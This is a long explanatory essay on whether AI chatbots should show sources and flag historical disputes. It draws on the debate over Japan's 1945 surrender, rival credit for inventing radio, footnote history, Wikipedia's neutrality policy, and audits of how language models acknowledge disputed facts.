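# Should language models show their sources and say what is disputed when they answer historical questions?

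## What makes a historical question disputed, and how a language model answers one

People with questions about the past now often ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a search engine that writes its own answer above the links. Both run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This works for a great many questions, such as what year the Second World War ended. But historians, governments and communities disagree about a good deal of the past, and a reader who gets one fluent paragraph often cannot tell whether it describes settled facts or takes one side in a decades-old argument. Chatbots and search engines could show where their claims come from and say how far informed people dispute them. How much either step would help depends on the kind of dispute and on how the model produced its answer.

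### Five kinds of dispute

The simplest disputes are about facts, such as death tolls. *Historians rethink Soviet role in Japan defeat*, in The Moscow Times, says the atomic bombings of 1945 killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki. *The War Was Won Before Hiroshima* (Alperovitz, 2015) describes a plaque in the US Navy's museum that gives 135,000 for the two cities together. Better records can narrow a gap like that, and so can deciding whether to count people who died of burns or radiation sickness months later.

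Other disputes are about causes. For example, two historians can agree on everything that happened in the last weeks of a war and still disagree about which event ended it.

Historians can also disagree about how to classify an event. They agree that millions of people starved in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933. Whether to call the famine a genocide depends largely on whether Stalin's government intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group or took the peasants' grain without caring who they were.

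Disputes about credit are mostly not disputes about facts, though they look like them. Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and honour him on a yearly Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audit how language models handle 21 such disputes. They argue that there is no hidden correct answer, because whom a country credits is a fact about the country.

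The last kind of dispute is about judgement, such as whether the bombing of Hiroshima was justified. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* distinguishes those who defend the bombings on grounds of military need or power politics from those who condemn them as needless or as an atrocity. Facts are relevant to the question, but two people with the same facts can still weigh the lives differently.

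Real questions combine these kinds. Someone who asks whether the United States "had to" drop the bomb is asking about cause (what would have happened otherwise) and usually also about whether dropping it was right.

### Why did Japan surrender in August 1945?

This question about cause is a good example because it has few serious answers, and specialists have debated them with one another in print.

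The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union, until then neutral in the war with Japan, declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria, the Japanese-held north-east of China, in the early hours of the 9th. The second bomb fell on Nagasaki later that day. In the early hours of 10 August, Emperor Hirohito told his ministers that the war had to end. He intervened again on the 14th, and the public heard of the surrender by radio on the 15th. Japanese officials signed the formal surrender on 2 September.

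Frank, in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, takes it as common ground that eight men made the decision: the six members of an inner war council, the emperor, and the emperor's closest adviser, Kido Koichi. They disagreed. Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori and his allies hoped that Moscow would mediate a peace, while the army's leaders relied on Ketsu Go, a plan to inflict such losses on the first American landing that Washington would offer better terms. In late July the Allies had demanded surrender in the Potsdam Proclamation, and Tokyo had not accepted.

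Sadao Asada, in a 1998 article, and Richard Frank, in his 1999 book *Downfall*, argue that the bomb did most to change this. Asada relies heavily on the emperor's statement to Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that such a new weapon made Japan less and less able to carry on and that it should end the war soon. He adds that the bomb struck the homeland without warning, whereas the Soviets attacked distant Manchuria, where the army had half expected trouble. Frank relies on the emperor's recorded words. In the surrender broadcast, Hirohito spoke of a "new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviets. In a private letter to his son soon afterwards, he blamed the defeat on commanders who had underrated the enemy and put spirit above science, though explaining why Japan lost is not quite the same as explaining why it stopped fighting that week. Frank also notes that the army's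 chief of staff told the emperor on 10 August that the Soviet attack did not cancel Ketsu Go.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues the opposite from an almost hour-by-hour account of the same days. Togo was still pursuing Soviet mediation on 7 August, after the destruction of Hiroshima, when he cabled his ambassador in Moscow to get the Soviet reply at once. The war council did not meet until the morning of the 9th, hours after Soviet troops crossed the border. On 13 August the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, warned that if Japan delayed any longer, the Soviets would take Hokkaido, its northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. After the war the navy's chief of staff told American interrogators that the Soviet attack had done more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. Hasegawa concludes that the Soviet attack alone would probably have ended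 the war before 1 November, the planned date of the American invasion, and that the two bombs alone would not have.

The timing of the council meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hasegawa himself reports that an aide spent the night of 8 August preparing a meeting for the next morning, before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet invasion. Hasegawa replies that the council needed a new summons, and that the speed of the summons shows alarm at the invasion.

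Much of the dispute is over how to read particular documents. In Togo's record of the 8 August audience, the emperor wants to end the war "by bargaining for more favorable conditions". Asada's English version adds, in brackets, "with the Allied powers". Hasegawa objects that Japan was bargaining only with the Soviet government that day, and that Asada left the bracketed words out of his Japanese version. Historians also disagree about the emperor's message of 17 August to his soldiers and sailors, in which he named the Soviet attack as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. Hasegawa counts it as evidence for his side. Frank answers that the emperor was addressing commanders on the Asian mainland who had refused to lay down their arms, and that the Soviet army was a more persuasive reason for them to do so.

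Frank and Hasegawa disagree less than they once did. Frank grants that the Soviet attack influenced Togo's group more than the bomb did. After reading Hasegawa, he also now thinks that the emperor's intervention did more to break the will of the generals in Tokyo than either the bomb or the Soviet attack. Hasegawa, too, treats the emperor's decision as the immediate cause of the surrender. The remaining question is why the emperor made that decision, and neither historian has a document that answers it.

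Alperovitz takes a third position, that Japan was on the verge of surrender and the bomb was unnecessary. Much of his evidence comes from American sources. He quotes senior commanders, including Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, who wrote in 1950 that the Japanese "were already defeated and ready to surrender". He also cites decoded Japanese messages about the approach to Moscow, and American intelligence advice that a Soviet declaration of war, together with a promise to keep the emperor, would bring surrender before any invasion. He suspects that Truman still used the bomb because some of the president's advisers wanted to impress the Soviet Union. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), a government study, had already concluded that Japan would have surrendered in the autumn of 1945 without the bombs.

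This account is the weakest of the three on what was happening in Tokyo. The commanders' remarks are good evidence of what American officers thought, but those officers could not observe the Japanese cabinet's deliberations. According to The Japan Times' *Only atom bombs could end WWII* (2000), Frank complains that critics of the bombing rely on the decoded diplomatic messages and neglect the decoded military ones, which showed that the army fully intended to fight on. Frank and Hasegawa also agree that the survey's own evidence does not support its conclusion. But Alperovitz is mainly asking about American motives, and that question stays open even if he is wrong about Tokyo. Hasegawa remarks that Alperovitz, in a book of more than 600 pages on those motives, never directly asks whether the bombs or the Soviets did more to bring about the surrender.

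None of the four disputes the dates, or that Japan had no hope of winning by August, that Togo was looking to Moscow for help, or that leaders in Tokyo cared greatly about the fate of the throne. Asada, Frank and Hasegawa also agree that the emperor broke the deadlock, that the bomb and the Soviet attack both mattered, and that Japan was not about to surrender before Hiroshima. Kort, in *Is the latest revisionist account right about Truman & Hiroshima?*, credits Asada's work in Japanese sources with establishing that last point, and Frank thinks Hasegawa's book settled it. History News Network describes a "middle ground" in a 2005 survey of the literature by the historian J. Samuel Walker: Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender on 6 August, but might have surrendered before the invasion even without the bombs.

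### Disagreement, doubt and denial

Contestedness is how much people who know the evidence disagree about a claim, and on what grounds. Uncertainty is how unsure one should be of the claim given the evidence, whether or not anyone disputes it. Claims are often both contested and uncertain, as those about the surrender are, but a claim can be one without the other.

Late in the afternoon of 9 August 1945, Kido met with Emperor Hirohito for most of an hour. By the end, Hirohito had dropped three of the four conditions that the army wanted to attach to a surrender. Hasegawa and Frank both regard the meeting as a turning point, and both admit that nobody knows what the two men said. They offer different guesses and call them guesses, so what was said is uncertain but not disputed. Historians may never find out, because the Japanese government systematically destroyed its records in the weeks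 before the Americans arrived, as Asada wrote in his reply to Hasegawa in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*.

The invention of radio is the reverse case. We can be quite sure that Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895 and that Marconi applied for his patent in 1896. The credit is still disputed because people disagree about which step counts as inventing, and more archival evidence would not do much to settle that.

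Whether a question is disputed also depends on who disagrees. In 1995 Americans argued fiercely in public over a museum text to accompany the Enola Gay, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) describes two conflicting national stories, while new scholarship, some of it Japanese, continued away from the public argument. A public quarrel is a poor guide to where specialists stand. In this case specialists do disagree. After a society of historians gave Hasegawa's book a prize, Newman published an objection titled *Has the History Profession Awarded a Prize to Another Flawed Book?*

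In a manufactured dispute, by contrast, denial or state policy keeps a quarrel alive although the evidence is not in serious doubt. Holocaust denial is a clear example. The evidence for the murder of about six million Jews comes from German records, the testimony of perpetrators and survivors, the remains of the camps, and population counts from before and after. When the denier David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel in London, the judge found in 2000 that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented the evidence. Giving denial equal space with the historical record would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equal when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. A weight-of-evidence statement, which describes how opinion or evidence divides, avoids that error.

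The same subject can contain both manufactured and genuine disputes. Historians of the Holocaust have real disagreements, such as when in 1941 the Nazi leadership decided on extermination. Whether a dispute is genuine depends on the evidence, regardless of who promotes it, so a government's involvement does not by itself make a dispute manufactured. The Soviet Union campaigned to establish Popov as the inventor of radio, but some evidence supports his claim.

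### Where a claim comes from

Provenance can mean the documents shown to the reader, such as the links under a paragraph, or the documents the model actually used to write the claim, which may be different. It can also mean the people or tradition the claim comes from, such as a witness, a ministry or a school of historians.

Historians care most about this last sense, and a list of links can hide it. Asada and Frank both write that Togo argued for accepting the Potsdam terms at a cabinet meeting on 7 August. If he did, Hiroshima had changed his mind before the Soviets attacked. An answer that linked to both historians would seem to rest on two authorities. But Hasegawa found that Frank had taken the claim from Asada, that Togo's memoirs don't mention it, and that the only testimony for it came from the cabinet secretary, Sakomizu Hisatsune, under questioning after the war. In his exchange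 with Hasegawa, Asada defended his reliance on a standard collection of documents whose editor "presumably had access" to Togo.

Traditions also influence which explanations people repeat. In the same exchange, Asada calls the Soviet explanation a long-held article of faith among Japan's left-wing historians and says it reached school textbooks. Alperovitz makes a similar complaint about the story that guides tell visitors in front of the Enola Gay. A reader would be better off knowing both remarks, though neither refutes the explanation it criticizes.

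### How a model produces its answer

Ask a model why Japan surrendered and it may work from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model, and training sets them. A training program runs a vast quantity of text through the model, which at each point predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Textbooks, scholarly essays, encyclopaedia entries and forum quarrels about Hiroshima all nudge the same numbers, and ordinary training keeps no record of which text moved which number. When a question arrives, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_H, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

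p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_H | y₁, …, y_H₋₁, x)

The model does not consult a document at any point in that procedure. If the user asks for references, the model writes those token by token too. Some will be real and relevant, others may not exist, and none of them records where the claim came from.

When a language model's training text agrees on an answer, that answer should be by far the most probable. When the text conflicts, the probability should be spread over several answers, and the one a user sees may be little more than a random draw. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three small models, using questions about facts that stay fixed, facts that change over time, and 694 disputable facts, which were found by looking for words that Wikipedia editors had changed and changed back. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, sorted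 the answers by meaning and measured the spread. The models' answers varied more for changing and disputable facts than for fixed ones. Wikipedia edits are a rough measure of dispute, though, because an edit war can be a genuine disagreement or a campaign of denial. The people who checked the questions also agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The other way to answer is with retrieval. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search, fetches some pages or passages, and adds them to the model's input next to the question. The model still writes token by token, but each token's probability now depends on the fetched text as well as the question. The system or the model then attaches links to the sentences. Only retrieval provides documents ready to cite, because it gives the system a list of named pages before the answer begins.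 Many chatbots decide question by question whether to search, so a user may get both kinds of answer in one conversation.

A model that retrieves documents can still write a claim from its weights and then cite a page that happens to match. Marjanović and colleagues found that supplied text shifted a model's answers least on facts about which the model was internally divided, and they expect retrieval to work less well on such facts. They tested older models with about seven billion weights each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Citation support is whether the cited page contains the claim, and citation faithfulness is whether the model drew the claim from that page. A reader can check support by opening the page, but ordinarily cannot check faithfulness.

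### Trust, reliance and perceived authority

Trust, reliance and perceived authority are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that a source will probably get things right. Reliance is using an answer without checking it. A student with an essay due at midnight may rely on a chatbot she does not much trust. Perceived authority is the degree to which readers think a text settles a question, and it can differ a good deal from how reliable the text is.

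A small study shows how wide that difference can be. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight strong high-school students to think aloud as they read eight texts about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution, and to rank them for trustworthiness. The historians ranked a school textbook last, below a passage from a novel. The textbook's claim that the colonists "stood their ground" contradicts eyewitness accounts from both sides. One student with perfect grades ranked the textbook first because, to him, it was "just reporting the facts".

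Sixteen readers' responses to one textbook passage are weak evidence about readers in general, but the student's remark is still informative because the passage was not even-handed. Its author called the colonists "patriots" and the shooting an "atrocity". The historians noticed this framing, which is the choice of emphasis, order and wording that tilts an account. The student heard a neutral voice, which is impersonal, even-toned prose with no visible author and no stated opinion.

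## The arguments for and against showing sources and disputes

Philosophers use the word testimony for learning something from what other people say or write. Nearly everything anyone knows about the past comes this way, since nobody can go back and watch the war council meet. The main argument for telling readers about disputes starts from this dependence:

1. A reader who relies on testimony needs to know whether competent informants disagree.
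2. An answer in one unattributed voice suggests that they do not.
3. So on a disputed question such an answer misleads, even if every sentence in it is true.

A reader needs to know who disagrees and where claims come from, because both affect how confident she should be in an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reader has no idea which is right, and historians who study it are right four times in five. After hearing one historian, she should be 80% confident in his answer. If an equally good historian then disagrees, she should go back to 50%. If the second historian agrees after working independently, she should rise to about 94%, because odds of 4 to 1 twice over make 16 to 1. But if he copied the first, she should stay at 80%. The accuracy of real historians isn't known, but the direction of each change holds. Asada and Frank, for example, make the same claim about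 the cabinet meeting of 7 August, but it goes back to one witness.

Philosophers are divided over how far an expert should give way when an equally qualified colleague disagrees with her. Conciliationists, such as David Christensen, hold that she should always become at least a little less sure. Their opponents think she may sometimes stand by her own reading of the evidence. A reader who has not seen the evidence has no reading of her own, so on either view she needs to hear about the disagreement. This argument applies only to disagreement among competent experts. Someone who falsifies the evidence gives the reader no reason to change her mind, so the argument does not support presenting Holocaust denial as a rival view.

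The claim that a single voice suggests agreement is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about what readers infer. If a doctor recommends an operation without mentioning that half of her colleagues would advise against it, the patient will probably assume that doctors agree. Wineburg (2007), in *Opening Up the Textbook*, writes that many students have no idea that historians argue. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, draw on earlier research to argue that people who cannot observe the quality of advice judge it by fluent language and a confident tone. They work at an AI company and ran no test of their own. But readers might discount a chatbot's tone, or remember from school that causes are arguable, and only experiments on impersonal prose can show how many do.

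If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it applies to more than leaving out a rival theory entirely. Wineburg describes a textbook that begins its account of American involvement in Vietnam with the Geneva conference of 1954, which makes the earlier war seem solely French. A history could as easily begin in August 1945, when Truman met Charles de Gaulle and prepared the way for military aid to the French. Both accounts could be accurate in every sentence and still give readers different ideas of who was responsible.

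The argument for saying what is disputed does not support false balance, which misleads readers in the same way as hiding a real dispute. It also doesn't require links, since a plain statement that historians disagree is enough. The case for showing sources depends on letting readers check claims and see which ones share an origin, which historians have been working on for centuries.

### What a footnote lets a reader check

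*The Footnote* (Grafton, 1997) traces precise citation to Roman lawyers and to the twelfth-century theologian Peter Lombard, who named his authorities in the margin. One of Lombard's pupils attacked one of these references as wrong. According to *Anthony Grafton Defends the Footnote* (Major, 1997), Grafton dates the modern form to the late seventeenth century. Descartes had questioned whether historical knowledge could be certain or useful, and scholars replied that readers could check an account built on careful study of original documents.

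In its *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023), the American Historical Association asks historians to leave "a clear trail" so that others can retrace an argument and check whether the sources justify each step. Historians should also state the limits of their arguments and report contrary evidence. When they teach, including through museums, websites and popular books, they should present competing interpretations fairly. The association allows looser attribution in textbooks and encyclopaedias, but still expects credit for recent or distinctive findings that the profession has not yet absorbed. A chatbot's answer is more like an encyclopaedia entry than a monograph. By this standard, it could give the date of the Hiroshima bombing without a source, but it should name Hasegawa when it repeats his argument that the two atomic bombs alone would not have ended the war before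 November.

Grafton claims less for notes. He says they persuade readers that the historian has done an acceptable amount of work, and they indicate the main sources the historian used. No number of notes can prove every statement in a text. Few readers have worked in the same archives, and to the rest a page of notes, like the diplomas on a dentist's wall, is only a sign that the historian is qualified.

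Two of Grafton's cases show both the use and the limits of footnotes. In the early 1980s Henry Turner, a historian at Yale, found that David Abraham had misidentified and misquoted archival documents in a book on the collapse of the Weimar Republic. Abraham's notes made the errors possible to find, but it took a specialist in the same German archives to find them. Grafton, a former colleague of Abraham's, accepts that the errors were real but rejects the charge that they were forgeries. He adds that reviewers later caught Turner, too, arranging documents to fit a thesis.

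The other case is Ernst Kantorowicz's 1927 biography of the medieval emperor Frederick II, which had no notes. Albert Brackmann attacked its claim that Frederick, at his coronation in Jerusalem, saw himself as a holy king like Jesus. Kantorowicz cited a German witness in reply, but Brackmann pointed out that the book had left out the line in which this witness distinguished the emperor from Christ. Kantorowicz published a volume of notes in 1931, but Grafton says readers still cannot follow how he got from that source to his conclusion.

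Some notes do not record the sources the writer worked from. Articles by the East German leader Walter Ulbricht carried references that collaborators had found afterwards to support an existing thesis. On the page, these references look the same as the notes of a student who spent months in an archive. Major reports that Leopold von Ranke, whom many regard as the founder of documented history, also added his notes after writing the text. These cases show the gap between citation support and citation faithfulness. The gap can be wider for a language model, since Ranke had at least read his documents before writing.

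Notes might still help readers who never follow them up. Zedelmaier (2022), in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of an Extraordinary Book*, argues that the main text presents the past as a finished picture, while the notes show that the picture is incomplete and open to revision. Times Higher Education's *Tiny outward and visible signs of the scholar's inward game* quotes Grafton as saying that footnoting encourages readers to be "rebellious, grumpy and critical". This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of footnotes to a dentist's diplomas, which exist to reassure. Links under a chatbot's answer could make readers more critical or reassure them, and argument alone cannot show which is more common.

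### Wikipedia's rule for disputed claims

Footnotes can show sources, and the most widely used rules for describing disputes are in Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. The policy suits writers who often know less than the specialists they summarize. Editors must attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and they must not state a seriously contested claim as fact or present an undisputed fact as somebody's opinion. Each position gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and the views of tiny minorities usually get none. The policy's example of what not to write is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes it, as if the matter were a quarrel between two activists.

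The rule is based on how prominent a view is rather than on the evidence for it. This makes sense for volunteers who cannot weigh the evidence themselves, but a view can be prominent because it is old, a government has promoted it, or its supporters publish in English. Editors also have to decide which sources are reliable and which disputes are serious.

People who agree that serious disputes among competent informants should be reported can still disagree about whether a particular dispute is one. Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" is an example. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, complained that the article stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide, although the claim was "highly contested". He proposed opening with the governments and legal bodies that have made or rejected the charge.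 Defenders of the wording could point to a United Nations commission of inquiry, which had concluded two months earlier that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects that finding.

Wikipedia editors have such arguments on public discussion pages, and anyone can read earlier versions of an article. A chatbot's user sees only the answer. Semafor notes that chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia, so a user may read a sentence that editors argued over for weeks and see no sign that it was disputed.

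### The view from nowhere

A deeper objection is that no writer can report a dispute from outside it. Standpoint theory, which grew out of feminist philosophy, holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society, and that marginalized people are given less credibility than they deserve. Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". In her view, people see more from a particular position that they take responsibility for. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that an account that leaves out the observer is only weakly objective. What she called "strong objectivity" also requires examining the observer's background beliefs.

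The American Historical Association agrees that all interpretations express a point of view, but it also insists that facts matter and that some interpretations are better than others. The date of the Hiroshima bombing is the same from every standpoint, so the objection applies much more to the choice of where a story begins or to the word "atrocity".

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) apply the criticism to language models in *From Bias to Positionality*. They accept that models are not people and cannot take responsibility for what they produce. But users read the output as though someone were speaking, and they argue that it always comes from a particular position. Developers choose and filter the training text, raters reward some answers over others, a company writes a specification, another company may add instructions, and the user's own questions also shape the answer. For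 example, the filter on one widely used collection of web text was meant to remove harmful material but also removed African-American English. Standpoint theorists mostly studied people who get too little credibility. Murray-Rust and colleagues worry that models get too much, partly because their prose sounds neutral, and argue that readers cannot contest an answer unless it is presented as coming from a particular position. They cite other people's work to show that models get too much credibility and did not measure this themselves.

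Neuman (2026) suggests nearly the opposite in *Justice After Identity*. A language model has no class, nationality or childhood, but it has learned from the writing of people with every kind of background, so it might offer a "view from everywhere". Neuman is writing about moral judgement rather than history. He also warns that training may simply teach a model restrained institutional language, and that one moderate answer can hide how people fall into groups with incompatible values.

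An answer that blends historians' accounts of Japan's surrender might attribute it to both the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack. Asada, Frank and Hasegawa could all accept that, but it leaves out what they disagree about, which is how much each event mattered. So even if a model did draw on every historian, its user would still need to be told who disagrees and about what.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, defend neutrality as something to approximate. They concede most of the criticism, agreeing that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance, that a moderate view is still a view, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. An answer that gives both Frank's and Hasegawa's explanations is more neutral than one that gives only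 Frank's, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of political neutrality, two of which apply directly to historical answers. With "reasonable pluralism", the model presents all the reasonable viewpoints, which is fair to them but produces long answers and may make weak positions look strong. With "output transparency", the model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted, which is clearer but doesn't remove the slant. In the researchers' tests of several models, GPT-4o presented multiple viewpoints on 99% of questions about political opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 69% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was right. These models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. Still, the results suggest that getting a model to present several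 views is easier than getting it to do so only when appropriate.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that neutrality is not worth attempting, but a weaker one to Murray-Rust and colleagues, because a closer approximation of neutrality may earn more trust and make the remaining slant harder to notice. In practice the two camps want similar things, since labelling a slanted answer is a way of stating its position. The label has to be specific to be useful. A reader who is told that an answer about Tokyo's decisions relies entirely on works in English has a reason to look for Japanese scholarship, whereas a general reminder that every account has a perspective gives her nothing to act on.

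### The case against display

Most people who ask a historical question want an answer, not the debate behind it. Someone who asks why Japan surrendered may have two minutes and no interest in how historians read the emperor's messages. Major reports that Grafton himself thinks today's large reading public regards the footnote as an obstacle, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a full set of viewpoints can overload readers. This is a strong objection to long surveys of opinion, but it has little force against a single sentence. An answer can favour one explanation and add that specialists still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about the surrender. If the question is open, a reader who wants the correct answer will want to know that. The objection also holds for questions with no serious dispute, where a caveat would only waste the reader's time.

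A more worrying possibility is that labels help Holocaust deniers, who have long wanted others to see whether the Holocaust happened as a matter for debate. A "disputed" label could make it look like one. Restricting labels to disagreements among competent informants would keep that label off the Holocaust itself, but deniers can also exploit real disagreements, such as the one over when in 1941 the Nazi leadership decided on extermination. An answer can reduce the danger by stating first what the evidence has settled. Labels may also lead readers to take every unlabelled claim as verified, including those whose disputes the system missed. Experiments on false balance are relevant to how readers respond to the wording, but good wording cannot fix missed disputes, which will remain a problem for any system that makes mistakes.

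Someone also has to decide which disputes to label, and for chatbots that is usually a company. A government could press the company to mark an inconvenient atrocity as contested, or to drop the label from an official myth. A company that leaves out all labels is still making this decision. If its chatbot gives only one explanation of the surrender, the company has decided that the others can go unmentioned, and users have no way to notice. Critics can at least object to a visible label. Naming the parties also helps, because a reader who learns that a UN commission made a finding and that the accused government rejects it can judge how much weight to give each, which she could not do from the word "contested" alone. Someone still has to choose which parties to name, so the objection is weaker but still stands.

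The last objection, which is particular to language models, is that a model may be unable to report why it produced a given answer. Bertina and Shakeri argue that the best anyone can get is an approximate explanation after the fact, so a model's description of its reasons or sources may be a plausible invention. This is a good reason to distrust any statement of the form "I based this on", but a much weaker reason not to tell readers who disagrees. Readers can check whether Hasegawa rejects Frank's explanation by looking in the two historians' books, without knowing how the model works. A system can also cite a page as support for a claim without saying that the claim came from it.

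When Brackmann challenged the biography of Frederick II, its author had to defend his reading in print, under his own name, and other historians could compare the defence with the book. A user who challenges a chatbot instead gets a newly generated answer, which may defend the claim or drop it but doesn't show where the claim came from.

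## Audits of whether models say that history is disputed

Chatbots already tell users about some historical disputes. To measure how often, researchers ask several models the same questions, usually many times, and sort the answers by how they treat the disagreement. The published results seem to conflict. In the largest audit, more than 95% of answers either presented the question as open or named a rival answer. In another, the best of 32 models gave both documented versions of a fact only about half the time. Most of the difference probably comes from how famous the disputes were, how the researchers worded their questions, and what they counted as acknowledging a dispute.

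### Who invented the radio?

In June 2026 Guey and colleagues used their 21 disputed inventions and discoveries to test eleven models from Chinese, American and European developers. For each dispute they wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and a set of questions that each named two claimants ("Was X invented by A or by B?"). They translated the questions into twelve languages and asked each model every version five times, with no other instructions.

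Another language model sorted the 75,896 answers into three groups. Of these answers, 60.5% presented the credit as open, 34.9% named a main claimant along with at least one rival, and 4.6% named one claimant as settled fact.

The last figure is more reliable than the first two. A second model also sorted the answers from nine of the eleven models, and its labels matched the first model's 97% of the time on whether an answer named a single claimant as settled fact, though such answers are so rare that most labels would match by chance. The labels matched only 79% of the time across all three groups, and about four in five of the mismatches were about whether an answer treated the question as open or named a main claimant and a rival. No human checked either model's labels.

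The middle group is also broad. It includes answers that credit Marconi and mention Popov in passing, even if they leave out that anyone disputes the credit. The audit is therefore better evidence that models rarely give only one name than that they explain the dispute.

Models acknowledged a dispute more often when the question named two rivals. They gave a single name as settled in 11.2% of answers to open questions and 3.1% of answers to questions that named two rivals. Part of this difference may come from answers repeating the names in the question, because an answer to "Bell or Meucci?" will often contain both names even if it dismisses one.

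About four-fifths of the questions in the audit named two claimants, because the audit asked about every pair in both orders. That pulls the overall figure of 4.6% towards the rate for those questions. Someone who doesn't know that a rival claimant exists can only ask the open question, so 11.2% is the better estimate for that person.

The rate also varied widely between disputes. For insulin, 23.6% of answers gave one name as settled, usually at the expense of the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. The rate was 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket, 0.8% for radio and zero for calculus. Guey and colleagues point out that in the worst cases a dominant English-language claimant, such as Frederick Banting for insulin or Robert Goddard for the rocket, faces less prominent rivals.

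This pattern cannot be the whole explanation. Alexander Graham Bell is just as dominant, and the telephone questions had the same mix of forms as the rocket questions, yet only 1.7% of the telephone answers gave a single name. This may be because the dispute over the telephone is itself well known. In 2002 the US House of Representatives passed a resolution honouring Bell's Italian rival, Antonio Meucci. A model trained on many texts about a dispute has more to draw on than one trained on only scattered mentions of the losing claimant.

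Grok 4.3 gave a single settled name in 11.5% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in 0.7%. Guey and colleagues attribute some of this difference to length, because short answers have room for fewer people. But Qwen3.6-plus wrote some of the longest answers in the audit and still gave a single name in 10.3% of them.

### The language of the question

Popov was named in 85% of Russian answers about the radio, but in only 48% of answers in the other eleven languages combined. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared in 98% of Chinese answers and 79% of answers in other languages. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared 15 percentage points more often in Portuguese answers than in the rest. Marconi, Bell and Newton, who are famous everywhere, appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language.

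To estimate the effect across all 49 claimants, Guey and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how prominent and how heavily commemorated each claimant was. Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds that the answer named him by 1.80 (the odds ratio), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 2.43. The odds are the probability that he is named divided by the probability that he is not. An increase of this size would raise a 50% chance of being named to about 64%, and a 98% chance by less than one percentage point.

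Popov is the extreme case. The average gain across all claimants was 6.3 points, and a few gained nothing. For example, Romanian answers about insulin named Paulescu no more often than answers in other languages did. The effect was largest on open questions, which give the model no names to repeat, with an odds ratio of 3.01.

The language effect may arise because a question in Russian makes continuations typical of Russian text more probable, and Russian text tells the story of Popov more often. The evidence for this is mixed. The effect was stronger for claimants with more public honours at home, such as holidays, banknotes and statues. But Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant for printing, has none that the researchers could confirm, and he still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained almost none of the effect. The models also nearly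 always replied in the language of the question, so the audit cannot separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it.

Whatever the cause, users have no way to notice the effect. A model is not wrong to tell a Russian reader about Popov, but a Portuguese reader who asks the same question may never hear of him, and nothing in the answer shows that he would have come up in another language.

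### Less famous disagreements

The results are much worse for facts that few people argue about. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, Wikipedia's free companion database. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes. Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, hurt more than it helped. "Reliably" is imprecise, though, and a model could mention most of the disputes and still fall short.

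Wikidata is also a risky place to look for disputes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked 557 obscure facts from it and found some that are contested, such as which country Cape Plaka in Crimea belongs to. It also found plain mistakes, such as an entry that credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to a bronze foundry. These facts were not drawn from entries that Wikidata marks as disputed, so the results do not show how many of Fane and Surdeanu's claims rest on such mistakes. If some do, a model that gave only the correct answer would lose marks on them.

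In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of low-ranked web pages for pairs that contradict each other about the same fact. They kept a pair only if independent, reputable sources supported both versions, and human reviewers checked the results. This left 1,094 questions, which they put to 32 models without access to the web. They instructed each model to give every version it recalled and to mention that sources disagree.

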